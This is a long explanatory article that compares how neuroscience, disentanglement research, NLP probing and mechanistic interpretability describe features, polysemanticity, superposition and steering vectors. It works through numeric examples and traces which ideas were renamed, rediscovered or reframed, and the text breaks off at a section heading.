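# Rediscovery and missing citations between representation learning and mechanistic interpretability

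## What do these research communities study, and what do they call it?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, one for each of its artificial neurons, called the layer's activation vector for that input. The network's designers choose the length of the list, but the numbers acquire their meaning during training, and nothing records what they mean. Anyone who studies a trained network therefore has to work out which parts of a list of several thousand numbers are meaningful and what they represent.

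Neuroscientists faced a version of this problem decades ago when studying brains. Researchers in generative modelling, language processing and AI safety have since studied it in artificial networks, often without citing the neuroscientists or one another. Some of the later work repeated earlier work and some extended it, but it is hard to tell which did which, partly because each community uses its own terms.

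### A layer with two neurons

Suppose a network that processes photographs has a layer with just two neurons. The layer represents whether each photograph contains a dog and whether it shows a night scene. The properties of the input that a network represents are called its features. Here are the activation vectors of two such networks for the same four photographs.

| Photograph | Network A | Network B |
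|---|---|---|
| Dog, daytime | (5, 0) | (3, 4) |
| No dog, night | (0, 5) | (−4, 3) |
| Dog, night | (5, 5) | (−1, 7) |
| No dog, daytime | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

In network A, each neuron carries one feature, which can be read directly from that neuron's value. Network B holds exactly the same information but mixes the features across its neurons. Its first neuron goes up for dogs and down for night scenes, and its second responds to both. Multiplying the first value by 0.6 and the second by 0.8, then adding the results, gives 5 for both photographs with a dog and 0 for the other two. The multipliers −0.8 and 0.6 identify night scenes just as well.

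Network B's points are network A's points rotated about 53 degrees around the origin. A basis is the set of axes used to describe activation vectors, and the neuron basis has one axis per neuron. Network B's features are perfectly separate along the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), which differ from the neuron axes. This is why researchers now usually treat a feature as a direction in the space of activation vectors, which may or may not line up with a neuron.

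Rotating a layer's activations leaves a network's outputs unchanged if the next layer's weights undo the rotation. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this argument with three concepts and treats rotation as the explanation of polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Its example, from work by Dreyer and colleagues, is neuron 1929 in the second-to-last layer of the image classifier ResNet50, which responded strongly to lipstick and to wild boars. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, agree that a rotation is enough to produce such neurons. Rotation may not be the usual cause. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, compare it with two other possible causes, noise in training and a shortage of neurons, and according to Shi and colleagues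 nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained network.

Some layers do give the neuron axes a special status, often by applying a simple function to each neuron separately. A common one, the ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. This changes nothing in network A. In network B, the night scene (−4, 3) becomes (0, 3), and the sum that detected dogs becomes 2.4 for a photograph with no dog in it. A network with such a function can therefore benefit from having its features line up with its neurons, and researchers call this a privileged basis. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) find a privileged basis in the parts of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, where such a function acts on each neuron, but not in its residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, because no operation there singles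 out any axis.

Two neurons allow only two perpendicular directions. If the network must also represent snow, the third direction has to overlap with at least one of the others. A set of directions that outnumbers the dimensions is called overcomplete. Shi and colleagues consider three directions spaced 120 degrees apart. Reading along one of them gives the full strength of its own feature, minus half the strength of each of the other two. When only one feature is present, setting the negative readings to zero recovers all three values exactly. When all three are present in equal strength, they cancel, and the network represents the photograph as if it contained none of them. Overcomplete sets are central to both superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, and sparse coding. Sparse coding describes each data point with a few elements from a learned,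 usually overcomplete set of directions.

### Four communities

Neuroscience has the longest history of these fields. Its researchers study how neurons, their connections and their patterns of activity give rise to cognition and behaviour (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024, *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*). *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) cites papers from 1962 and 1972 for neuroscientists' use of the word "feature". Neuroscientists have long debated whether the brain uses local coding, in which one neuron represents one concept, or distributed coding, in which a pattern across many neurons does. More recently, they have studied mixed selectivity, the tendency of some neurons to respond to combinations of task variables.

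The branch of representation learning that grew up around generative models assumes that a small number of hidden factors produced the data, and looks for a representation with a separate coordinate for each factor. For photographs of faces, the factors might include hair length, hair colour and the direction of the face. Researchers call this aim disentanglement. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) describes it and compares it to independent component analysis (ICA), a method from the 1990s for separating mixed signals. Recent papers tend to cite a 2013 review by Bengio and colleagues for the modern research programme.

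This community worries a great deal about identifiability. Factors are identifiable if the data and the assumptions determine them uniquely, up to harmless changes such as their order or scale. Someone who sees only network B's numbers needs some assumption to justify preferring one pair of axes to another, for instance that most photographs contain few features. Even uniquely determined factors may mean nothing to a person. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) gives the example of principal component analysis, a standard statistical method whose factors are well defined but often have no clear interpretation.

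Interpretability research in natural language processing (NLP) grew out of questions about which linguistic structures a model had learned, and in which of its layers or components. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) dates the field's focused studies of linguistic structure to 2016 and its first dedicated workshop, BlackboxNLP, to 2018. A typical tool is the probe, a small classifier used to predict a property such as part of speech from activation vectors. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, though the network may not use it.

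Mechanistic interpretability is the youngest of the four communities. Chris Olah coined the term and first used it publicly in a series of essays, mostly about image classifiers, that OpenAI researchers began publishing in March 2020. A 2021 definition quoted by Saphra and Wiegreffe compares the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. The community turned to language models the same year. Many of its members joined because they feared that such models could become dangerous and hoped that understanding them would help.

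### Which words match

Klindt and colleagues list the names that different fields give to the hidden quantities behind the data: sources in ICA, factors of variation in representation learning, latent variables in probabilistic modelling, features in neuroscience and mechanistic interpretability, and concepts in psychology. They treat these names as referring to one variable in an equation. This is fair for their purposes, since they argue that their theory works whether the quantities produced the data or a researcher merely extracts them from it.

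Outside that theory, the two communities' terms differ in meaning, and the widest gap is between "factor" and "feature". According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), causal representation learning, which also asks how factors influence one another, assumes that true factors generated the data. A feature in mechanistic interpretability is any meaningful information that someone can extract from a model's activations, regardless of how the data was generated. The dog in the photograph is a factor, and the direction (0.6, 0.8) in network B is a feature. A network that ignored the time of day would have no night feature, even though night would still be a factor in its photographs.

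The same paper lists four things that have been called features even within mechanistic interpretability: single neurons, directions, elements of a learned dictionary, and nodes in a circuit (a subnetwork that accounts for some behaviour). Saphra and Wiegreffe point to an older and broader usage, in which features are vector representations of data, whether an engineer designed them or a network learned them. A reader who moves between literatures can easily mistake a claim about one of these for a claim about another.

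Researchers disagree about whether polysemanticity is the same thing as what neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) equates the two, and He and colleagues list them as one topic shared by both fields. Shi and colleagues distinguish them, and they have the better case. Mixed selectivity concerns combinations of task variables. Its proposed benefit is that nonlinear mixing spreads a neural population's activity over more dimensions, which helps a simple linear classifier tell the conditions of a task apart.

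A neuron might fire for dogs at night but stay silent for dogs by day and for night scenes without dogs. A neuroscientist would call this mixed selectivity, while an interpretability researcher could reasonably say the neuron has a single meaning, dogs at night. No rotation of network A could produce this neuron, because the responses to the dog and to the night would still add, as they do in network B: (3, 4) + (−4, 3) = (−1, 7).

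The word "superposition" can also mislead, because it has two definitions. Klindt and colleagues quote a 1990 definition by Smolensky, under which a representation is superpositional if the vector for two things together equals the sum of their separate vectors. Network B meets this definition but not the one mechanistic researchers have applied since 2022, which requires more features than neurons.

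Whether a neuron counts as "polysemantic" also depends on the observer. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to both cats and dogs. The neuron has one meaning for someone who thinks in terms of mammals and two for someone who thinks in terms of species.

True synonyms are the minority.

| Words | Who uses them | Relation | Where they differ |
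|---|---|---|---|
| Latent variable / factor of variation | Probabilistic modelling / representation learning | Synonyms | Both name the unknown quantities behind the data |
| Atom / dictionary element | Sparse coding / mechanistic interpretability | Synonyms | Both name one direction in a learned set |
| Source / factor of variation | ICA / representation learning | Near-synonyms | ICA assumes independent sources; distinct factors such as hair length and gender can be correlated |
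| Factor of variation / feature | Representation learning / mechanistic interpretability | Overlap | A factor lies behind the data, a feature inside a network |
| Concept / feature | Psychology and others / mechanistic interpretability | Overlap | For Barez and colleagues, a concept is a unit of information and a feature is the structure in activation space that goes with it |
| Property that a probe can predict / feature | NLP / mechanistic interpretability | Overlap | Barez and colleagues require a feature to affect the model's behaviour; a probe's success does not establish that |
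| Entangled / polysemantic | Representation learning / mechanistic interpretability | Overlap | A neuron that tracks hair length and hair colour entangles two factors, but the two are hardly unrelated |
| Distributed / polysemantic | Neuroscience / mechanistic interpretability | Overlap | One concept across many neurons, as against one neuron with many concepts |
| Mixed selectivity / polysemanticity | Neuroscience / mechanistic interpretability | Overlap | Combinations of task variables, as against unrelated properties |
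| Polysemanticity / superposition | Mechanistic interpretability | Overlap | A rotation can produce polysemantic neurons without any shortage of dimensions |
| Disentangled / causal representation | Two branches of representation learning | Overlap | A causal representation must also predict what happens when someone changes one factor |

The last row follows *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026), which treats the causal requirement as the stronger one. A representation can split the data into independent factors and still misrepresent the causes.

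### Rediscovery, renaming and reframing

Saphra and Wiegreffe collect public complaints from researchers who thought mechanistic work was "not new", had appeared before, or reinvented existing tools. Each of these accusations needs a different kind of proof.

To show that a known idea has been renamed, a critic has to show that the old and new definitions cover the same cases, and one clear counterexample refutes the claim. "Latent variable" and "factor of variation" mean the same thing, at least as Klindt and colleagues use them. "Mixed selectivity" and "polysemanticity" differ in meaning, because a neuron that detects dogs at night fits only one of the two definitions. Ideas that differ can still overlap heavily, and results about one may carry over to the other where both apply.

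Rediscovery means independently finding a known theorem, measurement or working method that is specific enough to state in a sentence. Two groups that only share a topic have not rediscovered anything. A critic has to find the earlier statement, translate its terms and check its conditions, since a finding about word vectors may not hold inside a modern language model. Independence is the hardest part to show. A missing citation is weak evidence that the later group did not draw on the earlier work, because its authors may have read the paper and not cited it, or learned its main idea from a colleague who never mentioned the source. Drafts, talks and the authors' recollections are better evidence than a reference list, but they are much harder to obtain.

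Reframing restates a known idea in a way that adds something. Anyone who defends newer work as a reframing has to name the addition and show that the older version lacked it. Sparse coding may be an example. Shi and colleagues explain that classical sparse coding models each piece of data as a combination of a few elements from a dictionary. When researchers apply it to a network's activation vectors, they also treat the dictionary as an estimate of the features that the network itself uses. That is a further claim about the network, and it can be false even if the dictionary reconstructs the activations well. Whether the reframing succeeds therefore depends on evidence that earlier researchers had no reason to collect.

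A single paper might give an old concept a new name, repeat a known result about it and add a new result, so rediscovery has to be judged claim by claim.

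## What had research on generative models already shown about disentanglement?

Researchers working on generative models spent years studying which axes to use to describe a learned representation. The same question would arise in the first essays on mechanistic interpretability, which appeared in 2020. By then, researchers working on generative models had proved that data alone cannot determine the axes. They had also built models that seemed to find suitable axes anyway, and had begun to work out why.

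Bengio, Courville and Vincent set the aim of this research in their review *Representation Learning* (2012; journal version 2013). They contrasted disentangling with the older aim of invariance. An invariant representation discards whatever a task does not need, such as the lighting when the task is to recognise objects. But designers often cannot know which tasks a representation will serve, so they recommended separating as many factors as possible, such as an object and its shadow, and discarding as little information as is practical.

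Bengio defined success more exactly in *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013). A simple transformation of the representation, such as a weighted sum, should be enough to predict each factor, and ideally the sum should use only a few elements. Network B already meets the first condition, because a weighted sum of its two neurons gives the dog, so network A is better only by the ideal of using few elements. Much of the later work on disentanglement pursued this ideal by looking for one factor per coordinate.

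### When the factors mix linearly

Independent component analysis had already solved a simpler version of the problem. Suppose several independent sources, such as people talking in a room, reach several microphones, and each microphone records a weighted sum of the voices. ICA tries to recover the voices from the recordings without knowing the weights. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that this is possible, up to the order and scale of the sources, if at most one of them has a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. His paper had the title *Independent component analysis, A new concept?*

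Gaussians are an exception because rotating the axes can leave their joint density unchanged. Suppose two independent Gaussian sources, x and y, each have mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(x² + y²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates, (x − y)/√2 and (x + y)/√2, with the same joint density. The new coordinates are therefore also independent, and no method can tell the two pairs of axes apart, however much data is available.

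If the sources are Laplace instead of Gaussian, their distributions have a sharper peak and heavier tails. Excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, is 0 for a Gaussian and 3 for a Laplace distribution. If a coordinate is the sum of two such Laplace sources with weights a and b, where a² + b² = 1, its excess kurtosis is 3(a⁴ + b⁴). At 45 degrees, a⁴ and b⁴ are both 1/4, so the excess kurtosis falls from 3 to 1.5. An algorithm can therefore find the sources by rotating the axes until the kurtosis peaks. Principal component analysis (PCA) cannot do this, because it uses only correlations, and the coordinates are uncorrelated at every angle.

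The same method would work on network B. If the four kinds of photograph are equally common, each neuron in network A has an excess kurtosis of −2, and each neuron in network B has about −1.08. Rotating network B's axes until the kurtosis is as far from zero as possible recovers network A's axes, though not their order or signs.

### When they mix nonlinearly

Real images are not weighted sums of their factors. Turning a face, for example, changes the pixels nonlinearly, so disentangling photographs requires a nonlinear version of ICA. In 1999 Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that independence is no longer enough to identify the sources in the nonlinear case. Non-Gaussianity does not help, because a nonlinear function can turn any continuous source into a Gaussian one, which brings back the 45-degree problem.

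For example, two independent factors, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, can be mixed in a way that their joint distribution doesn't reveal. One can stretch each factor separately until its distribution is a standard Gaussian, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and squeeze each coordinate back to an even spread between 0 and 1. The new coordinates are still independent, but each now depends on both factors. The point (0.84, 0.50) moves to about (0.76, 0.76), and the point (0.84, 0.84) moves to about (0.50, 0.92), so changing only the second factor changes both coordinates.

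There was still a reasonable case for continuing, because the result concerns arbitrary mixtures, and real images might have structure that makes the right axes easier to find.

### The β-VAE

The best-known attempt is the β-VAE, which Irina Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017. It modifies the variational autoencoder (VAE), a model with two parts. For each image x, an encoder produces a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each of a few latent units. The model draws a random value for each unit from the Gaussian with that mean and spread, and a decoder turns the resulting vector z back into an image. Training maximises

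E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term, which is higher when reconstruction is more accurate, is the log-probability that the decoder assigns to the original image, averaged over the random draws of z. In the second term, q(z|x) is the distribution that the encoder produces for this image, and p(z) is the prior, a fixed standard Gaussian with independent units. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far q(z|x) is from p(z). Each latent unit contributes ½(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1) to it. This is 0 for a unit that carries no information about the image, with μ = 0 and σ = 1, and about 2.3 for a unit with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1.

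The multiplier β sets how heavily training penalizes this information. *Learning in Factored Domains with Information-Constrained Visual Representations* (2023) describes it as an adjustable balance between reconstruction accuracy and the complexity of the latent representation. With β = 1 the model is an ordinary VAE. With β = 4 the penalty for the informative unit above is 9.2 instead of 2.3, so training keeps the unit informative only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than 9.2. Researchers hoped that a model under this pressure would give each independent factor its own unit.

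Neuroscience partly inspired the model. *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016), which describes an early version, likens the training pressures to constraints on the ventral visual pathway, the brain's route for recognising objects. One of these pressures is redundancy reduction, which Horace Barlow proposed in 1961 as a principle for sensory neurons.

But the reasoning had a gap. A standard Gaussian prior doesn't change when rotated, so the 45-degree example applies to the model's own latent space.

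### Twelve thousand models

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) stated the difficulty as a theorem about disentanglement. Infinitely many one-to-one transformations of any two or more independent factors with a probability density leave the distribution unchanged but make every new coordinate depend on every factor. Each transformation gives a second generative model that produces exactly the same images. A method given only the images cannot distinguish the two models, so its representation must be entangled with respect to at least one of them.

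The paper acknowledges that this result may not surprise readers who know ICA, and it cites Hyvärinen and Pajunen for similar results from twenty years earlier. It reframes the known result in the vocabulary of a different field and adds an explicit construction of latent spaces that are completely entangled with each other.

The theorem leaves open whether the methods work on the images people actually use. To find out, Locatello and colleagues trained six methods, all VAEs with an extra penalty, at six penalty strengths with 50 random seeds on seven data sets, for a total of 12,600 models with ten latent units each. They used simple images, such as rendered shapes and cars, because all six of their disentanglement scores require knowledge of the true factors.

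Method explained 37% of the variation in the scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A poor setting with a lucky seed often scored higher than a good setting with an unlucky seed.

The researchers also tested whether good settings carry over by comparing the highest-scoring setting from one trial with a randomly chosen model in another.

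| What changed between the two trials | How often the chosen setting did at least as well |
|---|---|
| Only the random seed | 80.7% |
| Seed and metric | 62.6% |
| Seed and data set | 59.3% |
| Seed, metric and data set | 54.9% |

The last figure is close to chance, and someone with unlabelled data is in an even worse position, because the original choice required labels. Scores that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, did not reliably identify the good models either.

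Most of the methods penalise dependence among the latent units. As the penalty grew, the values randomly drawn for those units became less correlated, but the means of the distributions they were drawn from, which researchers usually take as the representation, generally became more correlated. Higher disentanglement scores also did not reliably let a classifier learn from fewer examples, although this expected benefit had been one of the main arguments for disentangling. Locatello and colleagues were careful about this last finding, since models that fail to disentangle reliably are a poor test of what disentanglement is good for.

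A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), stresses that the metrics do not always agree about what counts as disentangled. Modularity measures whether each coordinate depends on at most one factor, while the mutual information gap measures whether each factor has one coordinate that carries much more information about it than any other. Four neurons that all track hair length would do well on Modularity but poorly on the mutual information gap. In the original study, Modularity was the one metric that did not generally correlate with the others.

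### What picks the axes in practice

Some of the 12,600 models did disentangle their factors, so something in the training must have favoured the right axes. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, found one cause in how people build VAEs. They first proved that the idealised objective has no preferred axes, because its value stays the same if the encoder rotates its output and the decoder undoes the rotation. In practice, the encoder gives each latent unit independent noise, so the noise around a point can stretch along the axes but not diagonally, which breaks the rotational symmetry.

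Their worked example has a decoder with two latent coordinates. Noise with variance s in the first coordinate adds 50s to the expected reconstruction error, while noise with variance t in the second adds only 3t. The KL term penalises precision, which in effect fixes the product of s and t. If that product is 1, the smallest possible added error is 24.5, reached by keeping the first coordinate precise and letting the second be noisy. After a 45-degree rotation, the two multipliers become 30.5 and 22.5. Both coordinates now matter about equally, so making one more precise than the other helps little, and the smallest possible added error rises to 52.4. Training therefore favours axes that separate the influential directions from the uninfluential ones, much as PCA does.

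To check this explanation, Rolínek and colleagues let the encoder also use noise that was correlated across latent dimensions. On a standard set of simple shapes, the average disentanglement score fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder without noise. On artificial data with two linearly embedded factors, it fell from 0.99 to 0.71. Early designers had probably chosen independent noise to make the computation easier, hence the "by accident" in the paper's title.

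This mechanism is limited because it separates directions by how strongly they affect the image, which need not match what people find meaningful. If the dog and the night scene affected the output equally strongly and in perpendicular directions, every rotation would do equally well, and training the VAE would not favor network A over network B.

Another solution is to use information beyond the images themselves. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018), by Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, assumes that the researcher also observes another variable, such as the time of a recording, and that the sources are independent once its value is known. Consider again the two Gaussian sources with variance 1, and suppose that the variance of x rises to 4 in the second half of a recording. In the first half, every rotation gives independent coordinates. In the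 second half, the 45-degree rotation gives coordinates with a covariance of 1.5, which rules it out. Nonlinear mixing requires stricter conditions, but the principle is the same. Incorrect coordinates can be independent for some values of the extra variable but not for all of them. Khemakhem and colleagues extended the idea to VAEs in 2020.

A third answer came from neuroscientists, who wanted to know why single neurons in the brain so often respond to single, recognisable things. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) starts from the facts that real neurons cannot fire at a negative rate and that firing uses energy. Suppose two independent factors each range from −1 to 1. A neuron that encodes one factor needs a baseline of 1 to keep its activity from going negative. A neuron that encodes 0.8 times the first factor minus 0.6 times the second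 needs a baseline of 1.4, because both terms can reach their minimums together. If the factors are spread evenly over their range, two neurons that encode one factor each have a total mean squared activity of 2.67, while two that mix the factors in these proportions have 4.59 and carry the same information.

Whittington and colleagues proved that the lowest-energy non-negative code has at most one factor per neuron, provided the code is a linear function of the factors. The published proof for networks that see only mixtures of the factors omitted this condition. Jacob Zavatone-Veth spotted the error, and the corrected version includes an entangled nonlinear code that uses half the energy of the best linear one. The evidence for nonlinear networks therefore comes from simulations, where networks with all the constraints generally separated the factors, at least in their later layers, and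 adding a ReLU to a β-VAE improved its disentanglement score.

Independence also mattered in a simulated navigation task. The model developed separate cells for location and for objects when the objects could appear anywhere. When the objects always stood in the same places, the location cells' firing patterns warped towards them, as some experimenters had seen in rats.

This work is close to what interpretability researchers were saying at the same time about privileged bases. A ReLU and a VAE's independent noise both act on each coordinate separately, so rotating the features changes the loss. Whittington and colleagues knew of the parallel, and they cite *Toy Models of Superposition*, which had set out the mechanistic account a month earlier, as well as work on non-negative ICA from 2002. Their theorem assumes at least as many neurons as factors, however, so it does not cover superposition.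 A simple preference for sparse activity also failed to disentangle their networks, but this is weak evidence against sparse coding, which relies on factors that are absent most of the time, because the factors in those simulations were spread evenly over a range.

### Faces in the monkey brain

If brains and β-VAEs are shaped by similar pressures, single neurons might correspond to single latent units. Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, using existing recordings of 159 neurons from two macaques. The neurons were in a patch of the inferotemporal cortex that specialises in faces, and were recorded while the monkeys looked at 2,100 photographs of faces. The researchers trained β-VAEs on the same photographs and tried to predict each neuron's firing rate from the models'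 latent units. Their alignment score is high when a single latent unit accounts for most of the prediction.

The β-VAEs scored higher than every alternative, including ordinary VAEs, ICA, PCA, a deep face-recognition network and a hand-built model of face perception that had been the best available. They matched the full population of neurons about as well as samples of those neurons did. Across 400 β-VAEs, alignment with the neurons correlated at 0.96 with a disentanglement score that needs no labels. The researchers could also use just 12 neurons, one per latent unit, to reconstruct faces outside the models' training data. The next-best models, an ordinary autoencoder and an ordinary VAE, needed 30 and 27 neurons.

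The strongest evidence about axes comes from a control in which the researchers replaced the real neurons with random weighted sums of them. These sums carry much the same information in a different basis, but alignment with the β-VAE's axes dropped sharply. The neuron basis in this patch of cortex is therefore closer to those axes than a random basis is.

Single neurons are not necessarily the best units available. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) looked for more interpretable directions by clustering the patterns of activity that different images produced and deriving one direction from each cluster. They did this first in an image classifier and then in three sets of brain recordings, where their conclusions largely held. In the recordings that Higgins and colleagues had used, these directions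 aligned better than single neurons did. The two results are compatible because single neurons can align better than random mixtures of neurons without being the best units.

People also agreed only partly on what the model's units meant. Higgins and colleagues asked 300 people to choose a label for each of the model's 11 active units from 17 options. On average, 32.1% chose the most popular label, against 11.8% expected by chance, and agreement on individual units ranged from 10.9% to 70.5%. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that 11 dimensions are too few to describe a face fully. The hand-built model explained more of the neurons' overall activity when it could use all its dimensions. Soulos and Isik (2024), in *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles*, later applied a disentangled face model to human brain scans. They found that raters could interpret most of its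 dimensions, which also predicted the brain responses well.

### Smile vectors and steering vectors

Researchers usually inspect a β-VAE by changing one latent unit while holding the others fixed. Depending on the model, this can turn a face from side to side or add a smile. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) were the leading image generators of the late 2010s. Ordinary GAN training does nothing to align such factors with individual latent units, so users of these models looked for directions in latent space instead.

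Radford, Metz and Chintala showed in 2015 that they could do arithmetic with a GAN's latent vectors. They took the average vector for images of a smiling woman, subtracted the one for a woman with a neutral expression, and added the one for a neutral man. The generator turned the result into an image of a smiling man. Larsen and colleagues soon computed attribute vectors more systematically for a related model. For each attribute, they took the average latent vector of images with it and subtracted the average of images without it.

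Tom White described a weakness of this recipe in 2016. In a popular collection of celebrity photographs, women smile more often than men, so a smile vector computed from it also makes faces more feminine. White dealt with this by balancing the examples before taking the averages.

Steering vectors for language models are made and used in nearly the same way. A researcher records the model's activation vectors for text that has some property and for text that lacks it, subtracts the second from the first, and adds the difference to the model's activations while it generates text. Turner and colleagues, who popularised the method in 2023, used pairs of prompts as short as "Love" and "Hate". They cited the smile vectors of Larsen and White, along with earlier arithmetic on word vectors, and did not present the arithmetic as new. This one paper is little evidence of whether later papers also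 cited the earlier work.

Turner and colleagues applied the technique in a new place, the middle of a language model. A GAN's latent vector is its input, and the designers meant it to control the image. Nobody trained the language model to have such controls, and it was far from obvious that adding a fixed vector there would leave the text coherent. Steering therefore reframes the earlier work but also adds something real to it. White's warning still applies, because a difference between two averages picks up everything that differs between the two sets of examples, whether they are photographs or prompts.

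The success of these methods also shows that steering needs only the first half of Bengio's definition. Each feature must have a direction, but that direction doesn't have to lie along an axis.

### Identifiability theory since 2025

Klindt and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why such directions exist. They argue that networks trained to classify data recover the underlying factors up to a linear transformation, provided all the factors matter for the task and the network's representation preserves them. They illustrate this with images from GPT-4 and a separate image-recognition network. The network's vector for an elephant, plus its vector for a pink ball, minus its vector for a ball, is close to its vector for a pink elephant. In ten examples, adding the vectors for two things approximated the vector for both together much better than either vector did alone. Adding the pixels of the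 images showed no such advantage.

Recovering the factors "up to a linear transformation" leaves their directions unknown, because the transformation could be a rotation. The theory therefore predicts networks like network B, in which the directions exist but nothing identifies them. Klindt and colleagues propose sparse coding as a second step to find them. This step relies heavily on sparsity because the theory also allows for far fewer neurons than factors. In that case, as with the three overlapping directions in a two-neuron layer, the factors can be recovered only if few are active at a time.

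Song (2026), in *Understanding Language Models 1*, applies the same reasoning to sparse autoencoders. If a set of directions W and a set of feature strengths A reproduce a model's activations as the product WA, then so do the rotated directions WR and the counter-rotated strengths R⁻¹A, for any rotation R. Song concludes that sparsity is what lets researchers prefer one set of directions to all the rotated alternatives. This is the same ambiguity as with the two Gaussians, and sparsity resolves it as a non-Gaussian distribution did for Comon. The two conditions are closely related, because a factor that is usually absent and occasionally strong has heavy tails, and so a high kurtosis.

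Other researchers have looked for assumptions besides sparsity. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) tries to establish identifiability from how each factor acts on the data, whereas classical ICA relied on the statistics of the factors themselves. *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA* (2026) extends ICA to representations that do not come from a generative model, which is the situation researchers face when they study a language model. Both papers cite Hyvärinen and Pajunen's 1999 result.

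The guarantees hold only if their assumptions do, and real training can violate those assumptions. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations with different random seeds learn partly different dictionaries, much as the seed changed what Locatello's VAEs learned.

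## Were polysemanticity and superposition new ideas?

Researchers train sparse autoencoders on language models because they expect the models to represent more features than they have neurons. That expectation grew out of work by Chris Olah and colleagues, who in 2017 described what they would later call polysemantic neurons and in 2020 suggested superposition as the cause.

Neither idea was new. Cognitive scientists were writing about neurons that serve many concepts by the mid-1980s, and in 2016 a group studying word vectors used the terms "polysemy" and "superposition". The new part came in 2022, when researchers trained small networks that represented features in superposition and worked out when superposition occurs.

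### Neurons that serve many concepts

In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) applied the distinction between local and distributed coding to artificial networks. Course slides from the University of Toronto, where Hinton taught, define a distributed representation as one in which many neurons represent each concept and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

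The second half of that definition covers polysemantic neurons. The 1986 chapter focused on a milder case called coarse coding, in which each neuron responds to a broad zone, such as a region of the visual field, and the zones overlap. The concepts that share a neuron are then neighbours, so they are related. Hinton and colleagues also pointed out that coarse coding works only when the features are sparse, because when several features fall in a neuron's zone, its activity does not distinguish them. Sparsity later became the central condition in the theory of superposition.

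Researchers had seen polysemantic neurons before the word "polysemantic" was applied to them. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the history and meaning of the two terms, traces discussions of these ideas back to neuroscience in the 1960s and to a 1981 paper by Hinton. Most of these discussions were theoretical, but in the 2010s researchers began to report the phenomenon in trained image networks. One of the post's examples is a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues that noted neurons with unrelated meanings.

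In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe showed that the word "distributed" can cover a wide variety of representations. He described four ways for on/off neurons to represent 16 objects, one for each combination of four shapes and four colours. Olah (2023) goes through them in *Distributed Representations*, a note with the same title as the 1986 chapter.

| Code | Neurons | What is active for a green square |
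|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | The one neuron reserved for green squares |
| Semi-local | 8 | The neuron for green and the neuron for squares |
| Semi-distributed | Fewer than 8 | Two neurons that together mean green, and two that together mean square |
| Highly distributed | 4 | An arbitrary on/off pattern assigned to green squares |

The last two codes already represent more things than they have neurons. The semi-distributed code represents eight features (four colours and four shapes) with fewer than eight neurons, and each neuron responds to more than one feature. Thorpe designed these codes by hand to illustrate what was possible, which left open whether a network would learn one.

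### Adding vectors, and getting the parts back

The 1990 definition of superposition as the adding of vectors was part of Smolensky's attempt, in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, to represent structured information such as sentences in networks. Addition alone loses the structure, because "the dog chases the cat" and "the cat chases the dog" contain the same parts. Smolensky therefore multiplied each part by its role before adding. Let dog be (1, 0) and cat be (0, 1), and let the chaser's role be (1, 1) and the role of the one chased be (1, −1). Multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other gives (1, 1, 0, 0) for the dog as chaser and (0, 0, 1, −1) for the cat as chased. Their sum is (1, 1, 1, −1), while the reverse sentence gives (1, −1, 1, 1). To find the chaser in the first sentence, split its sum into (1, 1) and (1,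 −1) and take the dot product of each with the chaser's role. This gives (2, 0), which is halved to get (1, 0), the dog.

This works because the two roles are perpendicular. *Tensor Product “Variable Binding” and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Penn's lecture slides on the paper, lists two alternative conditions for recovering the parts. The vectors must be either perpendicular and of unit length, or linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Both conditions limit the number of vectors to the number of dimensions. Smolensky also analysed the interference that builds up when a network stores too much, so he knew the limit was soft.

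His work became part of a field in which researchers compute with very long vectors. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, 2021) lists tensor products among the field's main models.

### Three features in two dimensions

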